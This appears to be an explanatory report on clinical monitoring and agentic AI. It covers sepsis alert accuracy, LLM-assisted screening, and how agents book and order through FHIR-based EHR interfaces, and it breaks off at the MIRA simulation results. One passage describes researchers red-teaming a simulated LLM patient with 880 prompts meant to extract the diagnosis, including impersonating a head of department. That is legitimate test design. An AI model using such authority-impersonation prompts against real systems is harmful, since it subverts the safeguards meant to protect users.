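Frequent checks create a problem of their own. Imagine a hospital with 400 inpatients and a program that checks each of them every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. Suppose that 1 per cent of the checks concern a patient who is deteriorating. The program has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, so it raises an alarm on 90 per cent of those checks, and a specificity of 95 per cent, so it stays silent on 95 per cent of the others:

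```
400 patients x 96 checks               = 38,400 checks a day

Deteriorating:   1% of 38,400          =    384 checks
True alarms:    90% of 384             =    346

Stable:         99% of 38,400          = 38,016 checks
False alarms:    5% of 38,016          =  1,901

True share of alarms:  346 / 2,247     =     15%
```

The program is right on roughly 95 per cent of its checks, but about five in six alarms are false because so many patients are stable. Raising the specificity to 99 per cent would reduce the false alarms to 380, a much bigger gain than any improvement in sensitivity could bring.

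These figures are counts of checks, however, and repeated checks on one patient are not independent. The 384 checks might all concern four patients who were deteriorating all day, in which case all 346 true alarms would concern those four. If every check were independent, about 393 of the 396 stable patients would set off at least one false alarm during the day. But the same 1,901 false alarms could come from 20 patients, perhaps with chronic lung disease, whose usual readings fall outside the program's limits. Staff could deal with these alarms by adjusting the limits for those 20 patients. Missed cases can cluster in the same way, so a program that misses a deteriorating patient at 10:00 may well miss her again at 10:15.

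Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured how much a model's results depend on whether it is evaluated by patient or by prediction. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The researchers used data from 31,951 hospital stays near Boston to test a model from the EHR company Epic that recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random case with sepsis than to one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

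The model did well when judged by patient, with an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. This method uses a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and any other patient's highest score from the whole stay. It therefore leaves out false alarms that a septic patient set off days earlier. The short stays of patients without sepsis, a median of 4.7 hours, also improve the result because they leave little time for a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues then judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

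Muting an alert for eight hours after it fires, a common remedy for alarm fatigue, lowered the AUC further to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, useful alerts. An agent that "snoozes" a patient after each check could fail in the same way, unless a marked change in the data can cancel the snooze.

### Sepsis alerts before agents

Hospitals had software that monitored patients and alerted staff long before LLM agents. Sepsis alerts are the best-studied example, and their record was mixed from the start. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 evaluation that tested Epic's first sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It sent alerts on nearly one in five patients, only 12 per cent of whom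 went on to have sepsis, and it missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. It developed the model on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who led the evaluation, explained that the model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. An alert can count as a correct prediction even if it arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics, too late to help.

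The alerts were still useful despite their poor accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, includes a randomised trial at one emergency department in which an EHR flag based on Epic's sepsis score also notified a pharmacist. Among 598 patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so much of the benefit may have come from having a particular person ready to act. The review also includes a trial in Thailand, where an alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 per cent.

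Larger studies have reported fewer deaths, but with weaker designs. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Researchers analysed the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares quick with slow responses, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Staff may also confirm alerts faster on well-staffed shifts or in clearer cases, when patients would be more likely to survive however quickly the alert was confirmed.

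*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network from the University of California San Diego. COMPOSER compares each patient's data with the cases it was trained on and marks unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of giving a score. This keeps faulty or missing data from causing false alarms, and an agent could usefully do the same.

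In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared outcomes before and after COMPOSER began alerting nurses at two emergency departments. Nurses received a tolerable average of 1.65 alerts each per month, and they answered more than half of them by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. With the alerts, mortality among patients with sepsis was 9.5 per cent, 1.9 percentage points below the 11.4 per cent that a statistical model predicted without them. But mortality before the alerts was 10.3 per cent, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The improvement was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the researchers did not count unnecessary antibiotics given to patients without sepsis.

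### Sepsis alerting in 2026

Epic's second version, released in 2022, is clearly better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that it outperformed the original at all four health systems they studied. By August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals, although more than 100 organisations still used the original. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested it at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing the scores to staff. Together with the Boston-area study by Tuttle and colleagues, the results look like this:

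| | Wong and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits or stays | 227,091 | 198,494 | 31,951 |
| Adapted to local data | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUC, whole stay | 0.82–0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| AUC, single predictions | 0.75–0.86 (next 4 hours) | 0.84 (next 8 hours) | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |
| Flagged stays that involved sepsis | 13–26% | 11% | 14.5% |

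The steep fall that Tuttle and colleagues found is therefore not inevitable. Local training may explain part of the difference, but the studies also used different methods. False alarms remain a problem everywhere. The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within four hours. The score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital cannot simply copy another hospital's threshold.

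Timing is also still a weakness. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, an early sign that someone suspects sepsis, the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. The AUC also varied with the definition of sepsis, from 0.85 to 0.94 for the same scores on the same patients.

The evidence on survival is encouraging but comes largely from non-randomised studies. In *From AUC to Action*, Kshatri (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies in which alert systems were associated with 19 per cent lower mortality. He argues that hospitals should judge an alert by whether it changes care safely, not by its AUC. Two recent projects changed who receives the information. In *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, Pennic (2026) reports that mortality fell by 18 per cent after a New Jersey hospital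 group sent Epic's general deterioration alerts straight to emergency teams. In Lausanne, an algorithm classifies patients every six hours for dashboards on the quality of care. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* (2026) found that mortality among flagged patients fell on wards with the dashboards but not on control wards.

US regulators and insurers have begun to treat such monitoring as a medical product. In May 2026 the Food and Drug Administration cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor, the first "continuous" one to receive clearance, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an additional payment for hospitals that use the monitor. The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines still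 recommend screening with much simpler tools, such as the modified Early Warning Score, a basic bedside score, according to NEJM Clinician's summary.

### What an LLM adds to an alarm

Most of these systems use numbers and codes, such as vital signs, laboratory values and diagnoses. An LLM can also read the notes, where a doctor may have written that the patient's fast heartbeat comes from alcohol withdrawal. An agent could also choose how to follow up. For example, it could check whether someone has already taken blood cultures, look for a recent operation, and then alert the nurse or schedule another check in an hour.

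Reading notes at every check would be expensive. At 5,000 tokens per check, the imaginary hospital with 400 inpatients would process 192 million tokens a day, nearly all of them about stable patients. COMPOSER-LLM, which Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) present in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, avoids most of this cost by calling the LLM only when the original COMPOSER is uncertain. It works in these steps:

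1. Every hour, the software retrieves data on all active emergency patients through FHIR, and COMPOSER calculates a risk score between 0 and 1.
2. Below 0.5, nothing happens. Above 0.75, the system raises an alert without consulting the LLM.
3. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the LLM searches the notes for specific signs, such as fever or a suspected bacterial infection. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts.
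4. A probability calculator uses the signs to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure and influenza.
5. If severe sepsis is among the top five and the LLM has found a suspected bacterial infection, the system raises an alert.
6. The software writes the score back into the EHR, which can then show the alert to a nurse.

The hospital's system called the LLM service about ten times a day on average. The LLM mainly helped by reducing false alerts. In a six-week test on 754 emergency visits, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 25.1 per cent with COMPOSER alone to 58.2 per cent with the LLM added, while both versions caught 70.8 per cent of sepsis cases.

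The improvement is probably smaller than these figures suggest. For patients with sepsis, Shashikumar and colleagues counted an alert as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions. For patients without sepsis, they counted an alert as false only if sepsis ranked first, so an alert that ranked it third did not count as a false alarm. The system also ran silently, so nurses never saw its alerts. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, note that a silent test can measure accuracy but cannot show whether patients do better. Once alerts lead to treatment, accuracy becomes harder to measure, because if the treatment prevents the predicted harm, the alert looks like a false alarm.

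The division of labour seems to matter, because the system caught only 34.4 per cent of sepsis cases in older records when the researchers asked the LLM whether a patient had sepsis, against 72.1 per cent when the LLM extracted signs for the calculator. The LLM was Mixtral 8x7B, which is far weaker than current models, so a newer one might judge better. COMPOSER-LLM is also a fixed workflow in which the programmers determined every step. There are more proposals than results for agents that choose their own follow-up. *The Infectious Diseases Orchestrator* (Hanna and Medford, 2025) suggests continuous checks for antibiotics that do not match the bacteria found in the laboratory, and for early clusters of infection, but reports no trial of either.

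### Searching a whole hospital's records

Some monitoring covers months or years instead of hours. Rare diseases take an average of five to seven years to diagnose, and many patients who could benefit from genetic testing never see a specialist. *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches a children's hospital's records for patients who should have their exome or genome sequenced. Exome sequencing reads the protein-coding parts of the DNA, and genome sequencing reads nearly all of it.

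RESCUE divides the work among four LLM agents. One sorts thousands of diagnosis and test codes by what they reveal about genetic disease. Another uses these categories to train a conventional predictive model on past patients, and a third applies that model to every eligible child. The last agent reads up to ten notes for each top-ranked candidate, then removes children who have already had the test or do not meet the medical criteria. As in COMPOSER-LLM, a model that needs less computation shortlists patients before an LLM reads any candidate's notes at length. The agents run in a fixed order, and the researchers gave them tested scripts because the agents' behaviour was hard to control and reproduce without them.

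RESCUE screened 175,842 children using their records as of 31 December 2021, and the researchers then checked later records. Among children with high scores whom an older set of rules had also flagged, 26.5 per cent later had a genetic work-up, compared with 3.6 per cent of children with low scores and no flag. This suggests that the ranking is sensible, but doctors found those children without RESCUE's help.

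Children whom doctors had not investigated are a better test of its value. A genetic counsellor reviewed the charts of 15 flagged children with no later work-up, without knowing which group they came from, and judged that 12 were worth contacting about a test, which gives the reported precision of 80 per cent. With only 15 charts, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 52 and 96 per cent. The shortest lists also miss most patients. Requiring both a score of at least 0.20 and a flag from the older rules found 3.5 per cent of the eligible children in a separate registry of rare disease.

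RESCUE screened the records at a single past date, so its ability to monitor patients over time is still unproven. A hospital could run it every month, but the harness would have to store which children had already been reviewed and what their families had decided. Otherwise, the same children would return to the top of the list each time.

### Chatbots that start on a schedule

Consumer chatbots can now respond without a new prompt. OpenAI added scheduled tasks to ChatGPT in January 2025, and Google added scheduled actions to Gemini that June. A user can ask for a news summary every morning or a reminder on a certain date, and the program sends the stored request to the model at the scheduled time. ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, doesn't need a specific request. It researches topics overnight, based on past conversations and, if the user allows it, email and calendar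 data, and presents the results in the morning.

These features trigger a chatbot at set times, and Pulse also lets it choose what to look into. The patient on ramipril could use one for a reminder on the morning of her blood test. But unless she connects the chatbot to her laboratory results, it cannot find out whether she had the test, so a daily reminder would continue after she had been tested. A scheduled request to "check whether my result is back" would also need that connection, and the chatbot would still check only at the scheduled time, even if the laboratory had filed a dangerous potassium result earlier.

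## How does an agent book, order and write in hospital systems?

An agent changes a hospital record by making tool calls, which the harness sends to the EHR as requests. A tool call is a write action if it changes a record, order, booking or message rather than only reading it.

### From the model's output to the changed record

The harness gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. For the patient who went home on ramipril, the model's output on day 0 might be:

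```
tool:     book_appointment
patient:  P-417
slot:     S-2093     (day 3, 09:00, blood test clinic)
order:    R-88       (potassium and kidney function)
```

The software then takes five steps:

1. The harness checks the format. If the model has written "Thursday morning" instead of a slot number, the harness returns an error and the model can correct the call.
2. A permission layer compares the call with the stored goal. It stops the call if P-417 is not the patient in the goal, or if nobody has authorised this agent to make bookings.
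3. The harness sends the request to the EHR with an access token, a digital pass that shows which program is calling and what it may do.
4. The EHR checks the token and the content, stores the appointment and gives it an identifier.
5. The EHR returns the outcome, and the harness adds it to the log and to the model's next input.

A correctly formatted booking can still be for the wrong patient, so the permission layer has to check the patient's identity separately. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* (Truhn and Kather, 2026) recommends that tools also check units and plausible ranges. A kidney function calculator that expects creatinine in milligrams per decilitre should refuse a value of 90, which is normal in micromoles per litre but implausibly high in milligrams per decilitre.

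### Reading, creating and updating with FHIR

FHIR represents each part of a record as a resource, which works like a form with fixed fields. The blood test case involves five kinds:

| Resource | What it holds | In the blood test case |
|---|---|---|
| Slot | A period in a clinic's schedule, free or busy | Day 3, 09:00 |
| Appointment | A booking for particular people at a particular time | The patient's visit to the clinic |
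| ServiceRequest | An order for a test, procedure or referral | Potassium and kidney function |
| MedicationRequest | A prescription or drug order | Ramipril |
| Task | A piece of work, who should do it and its progress | The nurse's review of the result |

A program reads a resource with a GET request, creates one with POST and updates one with PUT. MIRA, the research agent in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026), uses the same three requests to order tests and read results in a simulation.

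An agent that updates a resource can erase someone else's changes, because PUT generally replaces the whole resource. Suppose the agent reads an appointment at 10:00, a nurse adds "needs an interpreter" at 10:01, and the agent sends back its own edited copy at 10:02, erasing the nurse's note. HL7, the standards organisation that publishes FHIR, describes a way to prevent this. The server labels each version of a resource, and the agent's update includes the label of the version it read. If the resource has changed since then, the server rejects the update and the agent has to read the new version first. However, HL7 acknowledges in its specification that many working systems do not track versions.

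The hospital design by Yang and colleagues uses a lock instead. An agent must lock a patient's folder before it reads, reasons and writes there, and the lock expires if the agent crashes. This stops two agents from overwriting each other, but it would not stop a nurse from typing directly into a separate EHR.

The server's reply includes a numerical code, and the right reaction depends on which code it is:

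| Reply | Usual meaning | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| 200 or 201 | The server accepted the request | Read the record back |
| 400 | The request has the wrong format | Correct it and try again |
| 403 | The program or its user lacks permission | Stop and alert a person |
| 409 or 412 | The request conflicts with the current record | Read the record again before deciding |
| 422 | The request breaks one of the system's rules | Read the explanation, then choose another option or hand over |
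| No reply | The outcome is unknown | Search for the booking before sending anything |

Servers do not use these codes consistently, so the harness should also pass on any written explanation that comes with them.

An order also needs a medical code that the laboratory's software recognises. LOINC, an international code system for tests and measurements, uses 2823-3 for potassium in blood serum or plasma. SNOMED CT covers a broader range of clinical terms. Oracle's *ServiceRequest REST Endpoints* lists both systems for orders, along with Oracle's own order catalogue.

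Local codes make this harder. In Epic's developer documentation, one sample message identifies heart rate by its LOINC code, 8867-4, while another uses the number 8 from a local list. Each hospital has to map such lists itself. An LLM could easily produce a valid code for the wrong test. It is safer to let the model choose a test name, such as "potassium", from a short menu and have ordinary software look up the code.

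### Booking the repeat blood test

On day 0, the EHR already holds the doctor's order for the test. The agent still has to find a time, book it and tell the family:

1. It reads the order and checks that it is still active.
2. It searches the patient's appointments, in case a clerk has already booked the test.
3. It searches for free slots before the deadline.
4. It phones the daughter, because the stored goal rules out texting the patient, and offers 09:00 on day 3.
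5. It creates the appointment.
6. It reads the stored appointment back and only then confirms the time to the daughter.
7. It records the booking and the next check in the goal record.

The request that creates the appointment might look like this in simplified form:

```
POST /Appointment
If-None-Exist: identifier=agent-bookings|P417-test-1

identifier    agent-bookings | P417-test-1
status        booked
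slot          Slot/S-2093
basedOn       ServiceRequest/R-88
participants  Patient/P-417, blood test clinic
start, end    day 3, 09:00 to 09:10
```

The "basedOn" field links the visit to the doctor's order. The identifier is the harness's own reference number for this booking, and it matters if something goes wrong.

The daughter may need a few minutes to check whether she can drive her mother to the clinic. The *Argo-Scheduling Implementation Guide Release 1.0.0*, a guide to booking through FHIR, defines separate operations to find possible appointments, hold one temporarily and book it. If the server supports holds, the agent can hold the 09:00 appointment during the call.

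### When the slot is gone or the booking happens twice

Without a hold, another patient might take the slot while the agent is on the phone. HL7 warns that a time shown as available does not guarantee a booking, since the scheduling system may also check permissions or the availability of staff and equipment. If the booking cannot be made, the EHR should refuse the request. The model receives the refusal, searches again and can offer the daughter 09:20. The agent has not yet confirmed a time with her, so it has no confirmation to correct.

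A lost reply is more troublesome. If the EHR books the appointment but the network fails before its reply arrives, the harness cannot determine whether the booking exists. If it sends a new request, the patient may end up with two appointments, one of which takes a slot from someone else.

The identifier prevents this on servers that support conditional creation. The line beginning "If-None-Exist" instructs the server to look for an appointment with the same identifier before it creates one:

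| Matching appointments | What the server does |
|---|---|
| None | Creates the appointment |
| One | Creates nothing and reports success |
| Several | Refuses, because the search was too broad |

The harness has to generate the identifier before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry, because a retry with a new identifier would look like a new booking. When the patient misses her appointment on day 3, the agent needs a second one on day 7. If the harness used one identifier for the whole goal, the server would find the missed appointment and create nothing, so the second booking needs its own identifier, such as P417-test-2.

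HL7 does not expect every server to support conditional creation, and Firely, which makes FHIR server software, warns that two simultaneous conditional requests may both succeed. The harness should therefore wait for one attempt to finish or time out, then search for the identifier before it tries again. A clerk's booking would not carry the agent's identifier, so the agent also has to search the patient's existing appointments. Oracle's servers attach a request ID to their replies, but it would not stop a duplicate because, according to Oracle's *Create an appointment*, Oracle assigns the ID itself and uses it to trace problems.

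A booking system can report success even when the appointment it stored differs from the one the program sent. According to guidance from NHS Digital, formerly the technology body of England's health service, the system may merge new content with old, apply its own rules or lack support for some values. If the status is "proposed" or "pending", someone also still has to accept the appointment. The harness can check the booking by reading the record back and comparing the patient, time and status with its request before anyone tells the family.

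### What the agent is allowed to do

SMART on FHIR is the usual way to give a program limited access to an EHR. The program asks for scopes, which are permissions for particular kinds of data and action, and the access token carries the scopes that it receives. In the current notation, "c" stands for create, "r" for read and "s" for search:

```
patient/Observation.rs    read and search one patient's results
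user/Appointment.rs       read and search appointments for a signed-in user
system/Appointment.c      create appointments with no user signed in
```

Scopes are one of several checks. Epic distinguishes programs for patients, programs for staff and "backend" programs that run without a signed-in user. Hospitals can have the software check that each function a program uses suits its type. The software also checks the individual user's permissions, so a request with the right scope can still fail.

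An agent that starts at 18:00 to look for a missing blood test has no signed-in user, so it would normally run as a backend program. Epic's software then checks the rights of a background account that the hospital has set up, not the rights of a particular nurse or doctor. For this reason, Epic advises developers to avoid backend programs whenever possible. If staff can also give the agent instructions, a clerk who isn't allowed to open psychiatric notes could ask it to summarise them. The EHR would check only the agent's broader rights, so the harness has to check the clerk's.

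A scope is also much broader than a goal. Permission to create appointments does not normally restrict the agent to one patient and one blood test, so the harness has to enforce that limit. It should do this in code, because a written instruction to the model can disappear during compaction. Permission may also need an end date. In Epic's guide for remote monitoring, a provider can end a patient's enrolment at any time, and the outside program must then stop filing readings. The guide suggests checking periodically whether the patient is still enrolled, for example once a day.

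### The Model Context Protocol

To connect an agent to a calendar, an EHR and a phone system, a developer would traditionally write three separate connections, and a different agent might need three more. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives such connections a common format. An MCP server is a program that offers some of another system's functions as tools. The harness gets a list of tools from the server, passes it to the model and sends the model's tool calls to the server.

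MCP and FHIR serve different purposes. An MCP server might offer the "book_appointment" tool from the example and create the appointment through FHIR when the model calls it. The model would not need to handle the format of a FHIR resource, but the server would still need permission from the EHR and protection against duplicate bookings.

EHR companies have begun to adopt the protocol. STAT (2025) reported in August that athenahealth was piloting an MCP server for its record system, and Epic's developer documentation now lists an "open.epic MCP". Such a server may only let an agent read data, not write it. An article in HIT Consultant lists appointment scheduling as a possible use of an EHR's MCP server, but it describes only fetching data from the record. A hospital has to check the server's individual tools to find out whether any of them can write to its systems.

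### Using the screen instead

When hospital software has no suitable programming interface, or the hospital has not enabled it, an agent can work through the same screens as the staff. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as a click at a certain position or text to type. The harness carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and repeats the process until the booking is complete.

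Connections for scheduling are far from universal. ASTP/ONC's *Beyond Traditional APIs* (2026), a presentation from the US government's health technology office, reports that 93 per cent of hospitals had implemented FHIR-based interfaces by 2024. But in a survey that year, only 26 per cent used a standards-based interface to bring scheduling or intake data from other software into the EHR. Another 42 per cent did so only by other means, which can include older message formats, custom connections and manual workarounds. For prior authorization, the figures were 24 and 52 per cent.

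The two methods fail in different ways:

| | Programming interface | Screen control |
|---|---|---|
| One booking | A few requests | Perhaps dozens of clicks and keystrokes |
| Typical failure | The server refuses and gives a code | The model selects the wrong row, or a pop-up hides the button |
| After a software update | Usually works if the interface version stays the same | May fail because a button has moved |
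| If someone else edits the record | The server can refuse an outdated version | The agent may not notice |
| Record of the action | The request, the program and the result | Actions under a user account, plus any pictures the harness saves |
| Built-in warnings | May not appear | Appear as they would for staff |

Small error rates add up over many steps. If a booking takes 20 screen actions and the model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it completes about 82 per cent of bookings without a mistake (0.99^20), assuming the errors are independent. A good agent will notice and correct some mistakes, but it cannot undo every action.

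A programming interface is therefore the better choice for most writing to hospital systems. One advantage of screen control is that the model can read drug interaction warnings when they appear, though it might also dismiss them. If an agent has to use the screen, it should have its own account, since an entry made under a nurse's login would look like the nurse's work. It could also check the result through FHIR, because many hospitals that do not let programs book appointments still let them read appointments.

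MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and Microsoft are trying a third approach for exchanges that nobody has standardised. In the ASTP/ONC presentation, Mark Kramer of MITRE describes "conversational interoperability", in which systems settle a request in ordinary language. In his example, a doctor has ordered an MRI scan for a football player's knee, and the insurer requires evidence of at least 14 days of simpler treatment. The two systems could request and supply that evidence without a predefined form. The authorization would still need a structured write action to appear in the EHR.

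### Drafting, proposing and committing

A product that "creates orders" may do any of three things:

- **Drafting:** the agent produces text, such as "consider repeating potassium", and a person has to enter the order.
- **Proposing:** the agent prepares a complete order in the EHR, which takes effect when a clinician signs it.
- **Committing:** the agent places an order that takes effect immediately.

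The technical difference between a proposal and a live order can be very small. In FHIR, an order's status field can be "draft" or "active". *ServiceRequest $servicerequest-create*, a documentation page from Redox, a company that connects health software, includes a sample order with the status "active" and the priority "stat", meaning immediate. A harness that permits only proposals should set the status itself rather than let the model set it.

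Sign-off lets a clinician catch errors, but the record can change between the proposal and the signature. Dennis Patterson (2018) raised this problem in an online discussion of CDS Hooks suggestions. A suggested update had no equivalent of the version check that an ordinary FHIR update can include. If an agent proposes a lower dose of ramipril and another doctor stops the drug before the clinician signs, the EHR should recheck the current prescription. Otherwise, the clinician might approve a change to a treatment that has already ended.

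How much approval an action needs should depend partly on whether staff can undo it. They can usually cancel an appointment made by mistake, although the patient may already have arranged transport. They can cancel a blood test until someone takes the sample, and a prescription until the patient takes the drug, but they can't take back a phone call that gave the wrong result.

Deleting an entry does not reverse its effects. Under the FHIR specification, deleting a record implies nothing about the thing it describes, so deleting a drug order would not undo a dose already given. Even routine entries such as home readings can trigger messages to providers, which is why Epic tells developers to file them promptly. Correcting a false blood pressure reading would not recall a message already sent.

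Truhn and Kather recommend an extra confirmation for high-risk actions. They also suggest labelling anything the system adds to the record with the question asked, the sources and tools used, the model version and a confidence estimate. Asking for confirmation before every action would be less useful, because staff who approve hundreds of harmless bookings may stop reading the requests. For the blood test, a hospital could reasonably let the agent book and rebook within the seven days but require a doctor's signature for any new order.

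### What EHR systems let outside programs write in 2026

Epic's public interface has a similar division. *By Interface Type* lists the functions open to outside developers, several of which exist in more than one release of FHIR. US systems now generally use R4, the release that followed STU3.

| Type of entry | What Epic's public FHIR list offers |
|---|---|
| Clinical notes | Direct creation |
| Vital signs and flowsheet entries (regular bedside observations) | Direct creation |
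| Allergies and entries on the problem list | Direct creation |
| Appointments | Finding and booking in STU3; only reading and searching in R4 |
| Drug, test and procedure orders | Unsigned orders through CDS Hooks |

There are exceptions, such as a function for adding outside radiotherapy summaries, but the list has no general function for placing a signed drug or laboratory order. CDS Hooks depends on a clinician using the record, so an agent that finds a missing order when no clinician is using it, such as at 3 a.m., would have to alert someone or wait.

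Booking is possible but looks less mature. Epic's *Scheduling* page calls its FHIR appointment services "prototype services". The public list has no function for holding a slot, so an outside agent would have to offer the daughter a time that another patient could still take.

Epic's software can do more than the public list shows. It accepts messages in the older HL7 version 2 format, and according to the *Developer Support* page, Epic offers private interfaces and further specifications to companies that join a programme for $1,900 a year. A hospital might therefore permit a write action that the public list omits.

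Oracle's documentation shows a more direct way to book, with an example in which a single POST request creates an appointment with the status "booked" for a particular slot. Orders are less advanced, at least in the newer interface. Oracle describes the new functions for tests, procedures and referrals as "pending production deployment" in EHR environments, so developers can build against the specification before hospitals can use the functions.

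Some interfaces to Spine, the system that connects national health services in England, do not allow updates, so NHS Digital's *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API* tells developers to check each one. Where updates are allowed, the program sends a PUT request that includes the version of the resource it has read.

Hospitals can also build agents with the EHR company's own tools, which may not face the same limits as outside programs. MedCity News (2026) describes Epic's Agent Factory as a way to create agents that work across several parts of the EHR, such as scheduling, referrals and the patient portal. Some tools have gone from concept to deployment in days or weeks. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that Epic announced further workflow automation at its annual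 meeting in August.

An outside agent could book the test for the patient on ramipril through Oracle's documented interface, or through Epic's older booking function if the hospital has enabled it. If the doctor had forgotten to order the test, the agent could not place the order on its own in either system. In an Epic hospital, it could prepare an unsigned order for the next doctor who opened her chart, but with only seven days to get the test done, it should alert the discharge nurse straight away.

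## How well do agents manage patient cases in simulation?

In a working hospital, an outside agent can rarely place an order on its own. Researchers can let it do so in a sandbox, a closed copy or simulation of a system where no action reaches a real patient. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, describes such a test of MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), which Dyke Ferber and colleagues built to manage emergency patients from the first question to admission. MIRA diagnosed more cases correctly than two groups of physicians working in the same simulation. In reports that the journal also published, the referees gave good reasons to expect a smaller lead in a real hospital.

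### A simulated emergency department

The cases come from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, and date from 2008 to 2019. The researchers selected 574 patients with one of eight diagnoses:

- appendicitis (148)
- cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder (129)
- pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (90)
- diverticulitis, inflamed pouches in the bowel wall (54)
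- pancreatitis, an inflamed pancreas (52)
- urinary tract infection (49)
- pneumonia (29)
- pancreatic cancer (23)

MIRA does not receive this list and has to name the diagnosis in its own words.

An LLM plays the patient and must answer only from the Boston doctors' written history of the illness and the patient's home medicines. If MIRA asks about a symptom not in the history, the simulated patient denies having it. A patient who gave away the diagnosis would ruin the test, so a physician read 933 conversations and found no leaks. The researchers then tried 880 prompts designed to extract the diagnosis, including one from a supposed head of department, and none worked. When they reworded earlier questions, the simulated patient's answers were consistent 99.4 per cent of the time.

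MIRA runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is well behind current ones. It has 11 tools:

| Tool | What MIRA can do with it |
|---|---|
| PatientHistory | Read earlier findings (pancreatic cancer cases only) |
| PhysicalExaminationRequest | Retrieve the examination findings in the record |
| LabRequest | Choose among 246 laboratory tests |
| UrineRequest | Choose among 28 urine tests |
| MicrobiologyRequest | Choose among 176 tests for infections |
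| RadiologyRequest | Order a scan of a particular type and body region |
| MedicationRequest | Prescribe a drug with dose, route and frequency |
| ProcedureSearch | Find operations and other procedures |
| ProcedureRequest | Schedule one of them |
| Plan | Ask a second model, o1-preview, for the next steps |
| Admission | Admit the patient with a diagnosis and end the case |

Ferber and colleagues count more than 85,000 options, but over 80,000 of these are procedure codes. When MIRA orders a laboratory test, the harness restricts the model's output to valid codes, so MIRA cannot request a blood test that does not exist.

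The requests go to a FHIR server, which returns the patient's earliest result from the first 24 hours. If the Boston doctors never did the test, the server returns "N/A". After 20 conversational turns, the harness makes MIRA finish the case.

### One patient with pneumonia

The supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* includes an example in which the patient turns out to have pneumonia. In simplified form, the case runs like this:

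1. The harness gives MIRA the patient's main complaint. MIRA asks about the illness, one or two questions at a time, and learns of a cough, fever and shortness of breath.
2. MIRA calls the Plan tool. The second model reads the conversation and lists the next steps, with alternatives in case a test is unavailable.
3. MIRA requests the examination findings, which include weakened breath sounds on both sides.
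4. It orders a long list of blood tests. The white cell count is 13.6, above the normal range of 4 to 10, which fits an infection. Creatinine is slightly high, a possible sign of reduced kidney function that can affect drug doses. Three tests come back as "N/A", including C-reactive protein, a common marker of inflammation.
5. It orders a CT scan of the chest and states the reason for it. The report describes a dense area in the upper left lung.
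6. MIRA diagnoses pneumonia, prescribes the patient's home medicines and two antibiotics, and admits the patient.

A chatbot could have recommended the same scan, but MIRA also had to fill in the request correctly, take in the result and continue without the three missing values.

The missing values limit the simulation because MIRA can see only what the Boston doctors chose to measure, so it cannot benefit from a good test that they overlooked. A result can also be a hint, because it shows that the treating doctors thought the test was worth doing. The physicians in the comparison had the same limits and hints.

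### Diagnoses compared with physicians

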